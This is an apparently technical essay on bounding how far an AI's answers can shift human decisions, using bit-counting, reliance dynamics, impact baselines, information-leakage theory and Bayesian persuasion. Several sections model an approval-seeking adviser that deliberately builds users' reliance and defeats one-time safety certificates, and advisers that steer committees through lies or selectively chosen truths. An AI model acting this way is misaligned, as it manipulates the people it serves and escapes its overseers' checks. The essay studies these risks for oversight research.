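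P(F with the answer) = (1 − ε)p + εd = p + ε(d − p).

Since d − p is between −1 and 1, one answer can raise or lower the probability of any event by at most ε. This limit is the same whether the answer is one bit long or as long as a book.

If the committee follows the AI's advice 5% of the time, an answer can raise the probability of site 5 from 0.001 to at most about 0.051. The probability can reach 0.8 only if the committee follows the advice about 80% of the time.

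The additive limit is useful for events that people could tolerate with an extra probability of ε, but it is weak for rare disasters. If a disaster has a default probability of one in a million and people follow the advice 1% of the time, the limit is about 1%, ten thousand times the default. Bit-counting can give a tighter limit on such events when there is a good random baseline. In the earlier example of a 50-bit key, a 20-bit message leaves the chance of guessing the key at about one in a billion even if the reader always follows the message. In that case ε equals 1, so the additive limit allows any probability.

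The model leaves out people who use the advice without following it. Oberman's example is a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. We can cover such cases by defining ε more broadly, as the probability that the answer changes what people do in any way. The AI affects the world only through what people do, so an answer that doesn't change what they do makes no difference to F. The same limit then holds with this broader ε, which may be much larger than the share of people who comply.

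An experiment on pensions illustrates the gap. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then saw an AI-generated recommendation of either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, and could revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. But 81% of participants changed something, and most of them moved about halfway towards the recommendation.

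If F is the event that someone's portfolio changes at all, the relevant share could be as high as 81%, not 37%. Choi and colleagues gave everybody a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have revised their choice without one. It also took place in spring 2024, and each participant got a single recommendation from models that are now old. People who consult a current system every day may follow it more or less closely than the participants did.

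### How reliance grows

The share ε can change as people use the AI. In Oberman's model, it changes from one round to the next according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

η measures how strongly the current message builds reliance. A flattering or very engaging message has a high η, while a plain answer may have an η of zero. The factor 1 − ε is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly as that share shrinks. δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round. If every message has η = 0.1 and nothing fades, ε goes from 0 to 0.10 to 0.19 and approaches 1. If 5% of reliance fades each round (δ = 0.05), ε levels off at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds.

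An adviser that maximises approval may give up some of it now to build reliance, because people who rely on it more also approve of it more. In the worked example, a message that builds reliance gets 0.1 units less approval now than the most helpful answer would. The message raises ε by 0.01 if the person doesn't yet rely on the adviser, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before.

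In a 15-round session, a reliance-building message sent in the first round pays off in the 14 rounds that follow. Its total return is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + ... + 0.95^14) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost of 0.1. A sixteenth round raises the return to about 0.102, and the message becomes worth sending. The adviser's goals and abilities are the same in both cases, so a test of the adviser alone would not reveal the difference.

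If the relationship never ends, the return on the first such message is 0.19, nearly twice what the adviser gives up to send it. The adviser stops after 64 rounds, when ε is about 0.47, because so little independent behaviour is left that another message isn't worth sending. An adviser that values each round at 99% of the one before stops when ε is about 0.90.

Suppose an inspector measures ε before deployment, finds that it is zero, and certifies that no answer can shift any event's probability by more than the current ε. The certificate stays true in every round because it follows from the definition of ε, but ε itself rises. Oberman proves that, for any proposed limit short of total loss, an adviser that gives enough weight to later rounds will eventually exceed it, whatever ε was at the start. A one-time measurement of ε therefore can't rule out a bad outcome unless the inspector also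 knows how long the relationship will last and how much weight the adviser gives to later rounds, though the result doesn't imply that every deployment ends badly.

Checking each message's immediate effect doesn't solve the problem either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Someone who hears "your plan is excellent, carry on" changes nothing that day but may be readier to follow the next piece of advice.

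An outside rule that held ε below some level would limit the effect of each answer, but these effects can still accumulate. If people follow each answer with probability 0.05, the chance that they follow at least one of 14 answers is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. If following a single answer is enough to cause irreversible harm, the 14 answers can raise the probability of that harm by that much. The bit-counting factor, which multiplies with every answer, still grows faster.

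### Fixed and updated baselines

When an AI gives many answers, we have to decide whether default behaviour means what people would have done before the first answer or what they would do now if the answers stopped. Suppose a rule allows the AI to at most double the probability of site 5 relative to the baseline. If the baseline is fixed at 0.001, the probability can never exceed 0.002. If the baseline is instead the probability just before each answer, nine answers that each comply with the rule can raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.512.

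Researchers who try to limit the side effects of AI agents face the same choice. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes an *inaction baseline*, in which the agent has done nothing since the start, from a *stepwise inaction baseline*, in which it does nothing from the previous step onwards. The inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own work, which is called *offsetting*. For example, an adviser that had talked the committee out of a site that floods could reduce its measured influence by talking the committee back into it. Updating the baseline at each step removes this incentive, but then all earlier influence becomes part of the default.

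Another option is to compare the world with its state when the AI was first switched on. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that this gives an agent a reason to interfere with other people, because they change the world too. The committee's default behaviour therefore has to include the ways it would have changed its mind, not just the opinion it held on the first day.

These incentives arise when designers reward an AI for having little measured effect. An outside check creates no such incentive if the AI's reward doesn't depend on passing it. The main difficulty with using a fixed baseline for an outside check is that, after a year of advice, nobody can observe what this committee would have done without it. The best available substitute is a group of similar committees that never had the AI, and such groups may become hard to find over time.

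Both versions also assume that doing nothing is an acceptable standard. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that an agent is then not penalized for harm that would also have happened if it had done nothing. If the committee is already heading for unstable ground, an AI that knows this and stays silent has not raised the probability of any outcome.

### When unaided skill declines

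Using an AI can also make the default worse, even if the AI isn't trying to influence anyone. Suppose F is now the event that the committee builds on unstable ground. A committee that does its own surveys makes this mistake with probability 0.05. After years of leaving the surveys to an AI, it would make the mistake with probability 0.3 working alone. If a rule lets the AI double the current default probability, the permitted probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

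Oberman's model holds unaided ability constant, so it omits this loss. Neither a limit on ε nor the memory resets mentioned earlier would prevent the loss.

It isn't clear how much skill people lose in practice. Liu and colleagues found worse unaided performance after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI. In the replication, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for those without an AI. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the drop. A fall in performance just after losing an assistant may reflect surprise or lower effort more than lost skill.

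*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no evidence that access to an AI harmed later unaided performance. The study's assistant gave complete solutions only to people who explicitly asked for them, and fewer than 40% of the participants with ordinary AI access did. Prompting people to reflect on how they were using the assistant reduced these requests and improved their unaided performance. So the size of any decline may depend on how easily people can use the assistant to skip the work.

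Evidence about longer periods is weaker. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys that link heavier AI use with poorer critical thinking, and concludes that surveys taken at a single point in time do not establish a decline in skill. Research on skills in general is more concerning. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which skill loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. Many people who use an AI still practise some of the skill, so their loss could be much smaller.

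The right default depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to introduce an AI should compare it with the committee that does its own surveys, and should count any later loss of skill as a harm from the AI. Someone deciding whether to switch the AI off tomorrow has to consider what the committee can do tomorrow. We can't use a certificate based on the current default to judge whether the AI was worth introducing.

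### Withholding predictions in Scientist AI

The Scientist AI proposal turns a comparison with no answer into an operating rule. In the version that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe, designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing a prediction, the system estimates the probability of H if it releases the prediction and the probability of H if it returns "no prediction" instead. It then compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

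estimated rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld.

The system withholds the prediction if the estimated rise is equal to or greater than a threshold α.

A threshold on log-odds limits the factor by which a release may multiply the odds. With α = ln 8, or about 2.08, the system releases a prediction only if it expects the odds of H to grow less than eightfold. If H has probability 0.001 when the system withholds the prediction, this allows a probability of up to about 0.0079, almost eight times as high. If H has probability 0.5, it allows up to about 0.89. This ceiling always stays below 1, whereas a ceiling obtained by multiplying probabilities can exceed 1.

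The rule therefore gives the kind of factor that message length couldn't. Suppose H is the event that the committee builds at site 5, and the system correctly estimates that naming the site would raise the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.8. The odds would then increase by a factor of about 4,000, whose natural log is about 8.3, so the system withholds the name under any threshold below that.

But this protection depends on the accuracy of the system's estimate. If the system wrongly estimates that naming site 5 would raise the probability only to 0.005, it releases the name under the threshold of ln 8, and the true probability still rises to 0.8. Bengio and colleagues advise a cautious threshold to allow for errors, and they argue that their training method is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. A bit-counting bound doesn't depend on such an argument,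 because it holds even for an AI that would lie about the harm.

The rule also compares each prediction with withholding only that prediction while the system goes on answering other questions. This is an updated baseline, so permitted increases can add up. Nine releases that each nearly double the odds can raise the probability of H from 0.001 to about 0.34. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment, which they compare with a system that returns "no prediction" to every question. They state that meeting the threshold for each prediction does not guarantee meeting the one for the whole deployment, which designers have to check or assume separately.

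Both comparisons assume that people consult the system and it refuses to answer, rather than that nobody consults it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice and that people do nothing risky as a result, and they say that other settings need a separate analysis. Medicine may be one of them. Suppose H is the event that a patient goes without a needed treatment, and its probability is 31% with no AI and 42% after the AI defers, as Jabbour and colleagues measured. A prediction that also leaves the probability at 42% doesn't raise it compared with withholding, so the system can release it, although the patient would have been safer with a clinician who had no AI.

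## No answer, with the best plan that could be made without it

Without an AI, the committee builds at the remote site 5 only one time in a thousand, because it doesn't want to build there. If it did, it could choose site 5 without an answer from the AI. We can therefore set the baseline at how likely F would be if someone without the answer were trying to bring it about, rather than at what people would do by default. With that baseline, the factor of 2^k holds again.

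### The guessing argument

A *blind plan* is one chosen without the information in the answer. The best blind plan for F is the one that makes F most likely.

Now take somebody who does receive the answer and who has a plan for each of the 2^k possible messages. A blind person can imitate them by picking one of the messages at random and doing what the informed person would have done on receiving it. Whatever the state of the world, the guess matches the AI's actual message with probability 1/2^k, and when it matches, F is as likely as it would have been with the answer. A wrong guess may still lead to F by luck. So

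P(F with the best blind plan) ≥ P(F with a guessed message) ≥ (1/2^k) × P(F with the answer),

and multiplying through by 2^k gives

P(F with the answer) ≤ 2^k × P(F with the best blind plan).

The earlier lock with eight equally likely codes reaches this limit, because a 3-bit answer raises the chance of opening it from 1/8 to 1. A 1-bit answer, such as whether the code is odd or even, raises the chance to 1/4.

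The guessed message replaces the clerk's random message. The person picks it and knows that it is a guess, so nobody has to deceive a committee. The drawback is that the best blind plan is often better than a random guess, so the ceiling can never be lower than the one from a random message. However, the baseline doesn't depend on how readers react to an AI. To find it for a lock, we only need to know how the lock works.

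The argument requires that someone without the AI's answer could carry out the plan of someone who has it. The committee whose rules forbid it to build until it has consulted an AI fails this condition, because guessing what the AI would have sent doesn't give it permission to build.

The argument also covers answers that save people a long calculation, because the blind person can guess the answer instead of working it out. Suppose the AI supplies a 20-bit number that anyone could work out in principle, but only with centuries of computing. A guess is right about one time in a million, so if no practical blind plan gives F a probability above b, the 20-bit answer can raise that probability to at most about a million times b.

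### Wanting the outcome and knowing how to get it

A committee that wants the plant at site 5 can build it there. If nothing else stands in the way, the best plan made without the AI's answer succeeds with probability 1, so the ceiling for a 3-bit answer is 8. The AI's 0.8 is below that ceiling, but the ceiling is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

The AI's whole influence on the choice of site 5 was to make the committee want F. The committee needed no information from the AI to build there. This baseline leaves out the change in what the committee wanted, because the best blind plan is one made by someone who already wants F.

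The ceiling still holds for people the AI has persuaded, because none of their plans can beat the best one. For example, an AI that convinces someone to use the earlier 50-bit key still can't fit the whole key into a 20-bit message. But few harmful outcomes are protected in this way. People who already have the means to release an AI or dismiss a geologist need only decide to do it.

The baseline is more useful when F depends on a fact that people don't know. Suppose the committee has 1,000 sites to choose from, one of them lies above an unmapped cavity, and F is the event that the plant is built there. Without the AI's answer, someone trying to bring about F would succeed with probability 0.001. If the AI knows where the cavity is and can send only 3 bits, it can raise the probability to at most 0.008. The bound holds whether the AI is helping a saboteur or misleading a well-meaning committee.

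| Target outcome | Best blind plan | Ceiling for a 3-bit answer | What the AI can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a lock with 8 equally likely codes | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening a lock with 8 codes, one of which has probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Building above the cavity, with 1,000 sites | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Building at site 5 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 |

The second lock shows how much the ceiling can overstate the gain. If one code has probability 0.5 and the other seven share the rest, someone who hasn't been told the code can succeed half the time by trying the most likely one, so telling them the code can only double their chance.

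### Leaks of a secret

Computer security has a matching result in research on *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret input. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith measures this by an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the attacker sees any output, that chance is the probability of the most likely secret, which Smith calls the secret's *vulnerability*. In the terms used here, it is the success rate of the best blind plan. The *min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the attacker's chance.

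Smith proves that if every secret is equally likely and the program uses no randomness, the leakage is exactly the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Each output narrows the secret down to a group, and the attacker's best guess is right for one secret in each group. With 8 possible outputs, the attacker is right for 8 secrets, compared with 1 when guessing without the output.

In one of Smith's examples, each voter in an election chooses between two candidates by flipping a fair coin. Six voters can vote in 64 ways, so a blind guess at all six votes has a 1/64 chance of being right. Publishing the tally, which can be any of the seven numbers from 0 to 6, raises that chance to 7/64.

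A series of answers can leak far fewer bits than it contains, as in the session that ended at a second "no". Suppose a password is one of a million, and an attacker may ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing. If each question is "is it this one?", a "yes" ends the search, so there are only 11 possible records and the attacker succeeds 11 times in a million. If each question is "is it above this number?", there are 1,024 possible records and the chance of success rises to about one in a thousand. Smith points out that a single question of either kind leaks one bit, so the leakage from one question doesn't determine how fast leakage adds up over a series.

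*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) extends the measure beyond guessing the whole secret. It uses a *gain function* to specify what each guess is worth. An attacker might gain from a guess that is close to the secret, or from learning one part of it. Here, the guess is the reader's action, and the gain is the resulting probability of F.

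Wagner and Kamath's *An Operational Approach* (2018) defines *maximal leakage* as the greatest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing any function of a secret. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut's *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2024) introduces a class of measures that includes maximal leakage as a special case.

When we know something about how the message depends on the state, we can replace 2^k with a smaller factor. For each message, take the highest probability with which the AI sends it in any state, and add these up:

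factor ≤ Σ max over s of A(m | s).

The informed person's chance of F is a sum over messages. Replacing A(m | s) in each term with its highest value over s cannot lower the sum. Each term is then that highest value times the chance of F for somebody who carries out the message's plan blind, which is at most the best blind plan's chance. Each of the 2^k highest values is at most 1, so their sum is at most 2^k, and the informed person's chance of F is at most 2^k times the best blind plan's.

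An operator can guarantee a smaller sum by adding noise. Suppose a machine replaces the AI's 3-bit answer with a random one 40% of the time. No message then has a probability above 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 in any state, and the factor falls from 8 to 8 × 0.65 = 5.2. An AI that knows the code of the eight-code lock can now open it only 65% of the time. Noise is an inefficient way to lower the factor, because randomising half of the answers reduces it from 8 to 4.5, while shortening the answer by one bit reduces it to 4.

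### A hint from someone who doesn't know the question

The factor of 2^k assumes that the sender knows what the reader is trying to do. *Haystack Hunting Hints and Locker Room Communication* (Czumaj, Kontogeorgiou and Paterson, 2020) studies the case where the sender doesn't know this.

Somebody shuffles n numbered cards and puts one in each of n numbered lockers. Bob has to find a particular card and may open only one locker, so without help he succeeds with probability 1/n. Alice can see where every card is but doesn't know which one Bob wants. She may send him a single number from 0 to n − 1, a message of log2(n) bits. The guessing argument caps his probability of success with the message at n × 1/n = 1.

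If Alice knew which card Bob wanted, she could send its locker number and reach that ceiling. Since she doesn't, the best chance that any strategy can achieve is only about

log n / (n log log n).

A simple strategy comes close to this. For each possible shift h, Alice counts the cards that lie h lockers past the locker with their own number, wrapping round at the end. She sends the h with the highest count, and Bob looks h lockers past his card's number. In an example with 52 playing cards, the best shift is 29, which leads to the right locker for four cards. If Bob is equally likely to want any card, the message raises his chance from 1/52 to 4/52, a factor of 4, while the ceiling allowed a factor of 52.

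No strategy can do much better, because the same hint must work for every card. Given a hint, Bob has a fixed place to look for each card. The share of shuffles in which exactly r cards are where he would look is at most 1/r!, which shrinks quickly as r grows. With n possible hints, Alice can usually find one that is right for r cards only if r! is at most about n. For 52 cards, this gives r of about 4, since 4! is 24 and 5! is 120. For a million cards, the proof shows that the factor is less than 11, even though the hint is 20 bits long.

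Czumaj and colleagues also consider a version in which Alice can't speak to Bob but may swap two cards, after which Bob may open two lockers. She can still send the hint. If it is 29, she swaps card 29 into locker 0, and Bob reads it by opening that locker first. An operator who counted only spoken messages would miss this hint.

An AI that answers a general question without knowing how the reader will use the answer may be in a position like Alice's, so its answer may help far less than its length allows. A certificate can't be based on this if the AI might guess the reader's purpose.

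### Feedback and entropy

Control theory has a limit that looks similar but adds bits instead of multiplying probabilities. It concerns *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the state of a system is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)).

Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, and a state that is certain has an entropy of zero. A controller that acts without observing the system is *open-loop*, and one that uses an observation is *closed-loop*. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

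entropy reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered.

The information gathered is the *mutual information* between the system's state and the controller's, which is the average number of bits of uncertainty that the observation removes.

In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, flipping the system without looking leaves them equally likely, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. A controller that looks first gathers 1 bit and can always leave the system in state 0, which removes the whole bit. If its sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it gathers and removes half a bit. A controller with a button that always sets the system to 0 could remove the whole bit without looking.

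Touchette and Lloyd give a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. After a controller makes its observation, it is in the same position as a blind controller that faces only the remaining uncertainty, so it can reduce that uncertainty by at most the blind maximum. The observation itself has already reduced the original uncertainty by the amount of information gathered.

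The theorem doesn't limit the probability of a particular outcome, because entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, not which ones occur. The entropy of a committee's choice is zero whether it always builds at site 1 or always builds at site 5, so an AI could move the plant from one site to the other without changing the entropy. If an AI raised the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand, the entropy of whether the disaster happens would go up by about 0.01 bits. This wouldn't count as control under the theorem, which limits only reductions in entropy.

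Measuring information by an average also causes problems. Smith compares two programs that handle a secret number, say 64 bits long. One reveals the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints 1. The other always reveals the last nine bits. The first is worse against an attacker with one guess, because it gives away the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves the attacker only a 2^-55 chance of guessing the rest. Yet the first reveals about 8.2 bits on average and the second reveals 9, which makes the first look slightly safer. Min-entropy leakage ranks them correctly for this attacker, at about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second.

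### What a 50-bit password can unlock

The alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that a system which observes N more bits about its surroundings can perform at most N more bits of optimization. To measure optimization, we give the system a randomly chosen goal and count how many bits of the goal someone could infer from the outcome. A system that can produce any of 1,024 outcomes on request scores 10 bits.

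The conjecture holds in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is a single bit, equal to the system's action *xor* a hidden random bit, so it is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. A system that can't see the hidden bit has no influence, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it does. A system that sees the hidden bit can choose the outcome, so observing one bit adds exactly one bit of optimization.

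A counterexample involving a password shows that the conjecture is false in general. Suppose the system submits a million-bit text together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the text becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is all zeros. Without the password, the system guesses correctly about once in 10^15 attempts, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. With the password, it controls a million bits. Observing 50 bits adds almost a million bits of optimization. Similarly, what someone can do after learning the password to a bank account depends on how much is in the account rather than on the password's length.

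This is consistent with the factor of 2^k. Suppose the target is one particular text other than all zeros. The best blind plan is to submit that text with a guessed password, which succeeds with probability 2^-50. Knowing the password raises the probability to 1, a factor of 2^50. The same factor applies to every text except all zeros. The optimization score is so high because Wentworth's measure counts how many outcomes a system can choose between, and knowing the password lets it choose any of these texts. The guessing argument only limits how much more likely the system can make any one outcome.

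The password example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, although it seems to contradict it. Suppose a computer's memory holds a million random bits, and a controller can erase them only by entering a 50-bit password. A controller that knows the password can remove a million bits of entropy, while a blind controller removes almost none. The theorem still holds because its blind term is a maximum over all the ways the system might have started, as the second of the two papers states explicitly. These include the case where everybody already knows the password, so that even a blind controller can remove the full million bits. A certificate needs to compare the informed controller with a blind one that faces the same uncertainty, and the theorem doesn't make that comparison.

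### Uninformed policies

Marklund and colleagues use a blind baseline to define catastrophe. They call an AI's policy *uninformed* if it contains no information about its environment or what its designers want. Their example is a robot that is run by a randomly initialised neural network and will probably fall over and lie there. They define the *contemporary value* as the highest expected reward that any uninformed policy can achieve, with reward measured by what the designers truly want.

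They compare this with an AI that understands its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. The best expected reward from such an AI is the *primordial value*, which they expect to be much lower, because a very capable AI might rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to human wishes. They count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two values.

Only the AI is blind in this comparison. In the example of an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid, the contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. Those people know a great deal about grids, but they are part of the AI's environment. The baseline is therefore close to the default behaviour of people without an AI, whereas in the lock example the blind person had to do everything alone.

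Marklund and colleagues' baseline also uses the best blind plan for a good outcome, while a steering bound needs the best blind plan for a bad one. The two are connected if, as they expect in many settings, all uninformed policies do about equally well. Suppose each uninformed policy has an expected reward of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Then none can have more than a 1% chance of an outcome worth zero or less, since a higher chance would pull the average below 0.99. By the guessing argument, an AI whose policy depends on only three bits of information about the world could raise that chance to at most 8%. Any useful AI learns far more than three bits, so this bound gives no assurance about a real system, but it fits their view that the danger comes from competence.

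Marklund and colleagues also count bits, but they count the bits the AI receives from its designers about what the designers want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI stays above the threshold only if it receives a very large number of these bits. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the primordial value plus half its standard deviation is 0.01. If even a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome only one time in a million, their formula requires at least 2.3 million bits. One of the conditions is that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is unrealistic, but they argue that relaxing it wouldn't help much.

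They also prove that an AI can beat the contemporary value with very little information about what people want, provided that a penalty on its policy's average divergence from the best uninformed policies keeps it close enough to them. The proof shows that a suitable goal and penalty exist but doesn't provide a way to find them.

### Readers who know the AI's aims

A blind baseline can also measure how much an answer helps. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a reader who has to guess a string of n bits, knowing only how likely each string is. An AI sees the true string but wants the reader to guess 1 as often as possible. It commits in advance to a rule for choosing its messages. The reader knows the rule and makes the best guess after each message.

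If the blind reader gets R of the n bits right on average, a reader who receives the AI's messages provably gets at most (n + R)/2 right. With 100 bits and a blind score of 60, the limit is 80. A blind reader can always get at least half the bits right, so the AI's messages can improve the score by a factor of at most 3/2. By contrast, an honest AI could send the whole string, which would raise the score from 60 to 100.

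This limit comes from a conflict between the AI, which wants the reader to guess 1, and the reader, who wants to guess correctly. It would be the same however long the AI's message was. Suppose each guess earns one point for being correct and another for being 1. The total can be 2 if the true bit is 1, but only 1 if it is 0, because a guess of 1 is then wrong. So beyond a certain point, every extra guess of 1 that the AI obtains means one fewer correct guess.

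The AI can always get a fair number of 1s by using a decoy. It draws a second string at random, with the same probabilities as the real one, and shows the reader both without revealing which is which. Wherever either string has a 1, guessing 1 is at least as good for the reader as guessing 0. The AI's favourite rule must produce at least as many 1s as this one, so the reader makes at most (n + R)/2 correct guesses.

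The reader often gains less. If the bits are independent, the AI's best rule leaves the reader no better off than with no message. Wherever a 0 is more likely than a 1, the AI recommends 1 so often that the reader is only just willing to follow the recommendation, which cancels any accuracy the message could have added. When the bits are related, a message meant to influence one guess can reveal something about another bit. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example in which the reader's score improves by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, so the highest possible factor is between that and 1.5.

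In this model the AI can't make the reader's guesses worse than blind ones, because a reader who knows the AI's rule can ignore any message that doesn't help. But if a reader mistook the same AI for an honest adviser and it told them that every bit is 1, they would guess 1 throughout and could get most of the string wrong.

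## An honest answer

An honest AI that sends Yachbes and Tardos's reader the whole string has a large influence compared with blind guessing, but people consult an AI to be influenced in this way. A baseline without the AI's answer counts this influence in the same way as the influence of a lie.

With an honest answer as the baseline, telling the truth doesn't count as steering. Suppose site 5 is the best of the eight. An AI that names it raises the probability of building there from the default of 0.001 to 0.8, but an honest source would have done the same, so the factor relative to this baseline is 1. We judge human advisers in much the same way. A doctor's diagnosis can persuade a patient to have an operation, and most people would object to that influence only if the doctor had lied or left something out.

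The Scientist AI proposal relies on this idea. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the nonprofit LawZero, argues that developers train current assistants to please, which teaches them to choose outputs for their effects and leads to problems such as flattery. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that building honesty into an AI is a way to achieve safety.

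### When only one answer is honest

Now suppose the best site is site 2. An honest source always sends "site 2", and site 5 gets the plant with probability 0.02. The AI that aims at site 5 sends "site 5" instead, which raises that probability to 0.8, a factor of 40. The answer has only 3 bits, so the factor was supposed to be at most 8.

The bound fails because the honest source never sends "site 5" in this state, while the AI always does, so the largest ratio is infinite. No value of k changes this, because the honest source gives seven of the eight messages zero probability, and the bound requires a positive minimum probability for every message. The factor is 40 rather than infinite only because the committee sometimes builds at site 5 after hearing another name.

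Averaging over many decisions doesn't solve the problem. If site 5 is the best site a tenth of the time, honesty gives F an average probability of

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098,

and the AI's 0.8 is 8.2 times that, still above 8. If each site is best equally often, the honest average rises to 0.1175, the same as for a random name, and the factor falls to 6.8.

But that works only when F concerns one fixed site. Suppose F is instead the event that the plant goes to the worst of the eight sites, whichever that is, and the committee reacts to every name as it does to site 5. Honest answers always leave the probability of F at 0.02, and an AI that names the worst site raises it to 0.8. This is a factor of 40, even if both sources send each name equally often over many decisions. People who worry about lies are probably worried about events like this one, which happen because the answer was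 false.

### Two ways to restore a bound

One way is to compare the AI with a reporter who is usually honest but sometimes errs. With probability ε the reporter sends a message drawn uniformly at random, and otherwise sends the honest answer. Here ε is an error rate, not the share of people who follow advice. Every k-bit message then has a probability of at least ε/2^k, which is the floor the bound needs, so the factor is at most 2^k/ε. For a 3-bit answer and a reporter who errs one time in ten, that is 80.

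When site 5 isn't the best site, this reporter gives F a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1175, or about 0.03, and the ceiling is 2.38. The ceiling is even less informative for a more honest reporter. With one error in a hundred, the ceiling is 16.8. It falls to the random-message ceiling of 0.94 only if the reporter always guesses.

The repair is useful when F is very rare and somebody knows the reporter's record. If F follows at most one in 100,000 reports from a source that errs one time in ten, a 3-bit answer from the AI can raise F's probability to at most 0.0008. This bound still requires the errors to be spread over all the messages. A surveyor who sometimes confuses neighbouring sites, but would never name site 5 when site 2 was best, provides no floor for "site 5".

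The other way is to keep the baseline honest and restrict the AI. Suppose a question has n honest answers, and the baseline picks one of them uniformly at random. If the AI may also send only one of those n answers, the largest ratio of the AI's probability to the baseline's is at most 1/(1/n) = n. When sites 2, 5 and 7 tie for best, the baseline probability of F is (0.8 + 0.02 + 0.02)/3 = 0.28. The ceiling is therefore 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, and the AI reaches 0.8 by naming site 5. When site 5 isn't among the best, the AI can't name it, and the probability of F stays at 0.02.

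This factor doesn't depend on the length of the message, so even a long report can have a small n. But somebody has to enforce the restriction by recognising dishonest answers. That is feasible when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with the factors of a large number. It is harder when choosing a site for a plant, because a committee that could recognise the best site would have little need to ask for advice.

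The number of honest answers also grows quickly if honesty only means saying nothing false. Suppose ten facts bear on the choice of site and the AI may mention any selection of them. There are 1,024 selections, and all of them are true. The limit on the factor is then the same as for a 10-bit message with a random baseline.

### Choosing which truths come out

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much someone can gain by controlling which truths another person learns. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The prosecutor and the judge both put the chance of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

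With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A full investigation reveals the truth every time, so the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all defendants. Half of these are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

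| What the judge learns | Probability of conviction | Probability of conviction if innocent | Probability that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The whole truth | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| The result of the prosecutor's preferred investigation | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.7 |

The prosecutor never lies, yet the judge is right no more often than if the judge had no information. Likewise, the reader in Yachbes and Tardos's model gains nothing when the bits are independent.

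The investigation's result is a single bit, "incriminated" or "cleared", and it doubles the rate of conviction compared with the whole truth. This looks like the limit for a one-bit message, but it comes from the judge's rationality. A rational judge's belief in the defendant's guilt goes up after some results and down after others, and it has to average out at the original 0.3. If the judge convicts only when that belief is at least t, then

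P(conviction) × t ≤ 0.3, so P(conviction) ≤ 0.3/t.

With t = 0.5 the limit is 0.6. A judge who required only a 0.4 chance of guilt would convict up to 75% of the time, which is 2.5 times the honest rate, and the prosecutor would still need only one bit. A judge who required 0.9 would convict at most a third of the time, only 1.11 times the honest rate. A longer message wouldn't help the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a message that just recommends an action can do as well as any other.

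They also prove that the prosecutor could gain no more under other rules of communication, including rules that allow lying, because a rational judge would take the lies into account. So the limit of 0.6 also applies to a dishonest prosecutor. A judge who wrongly believed that the investigation always found the truth would lose this protection, because the prosecutor could design an investigation that incriminated everybody.

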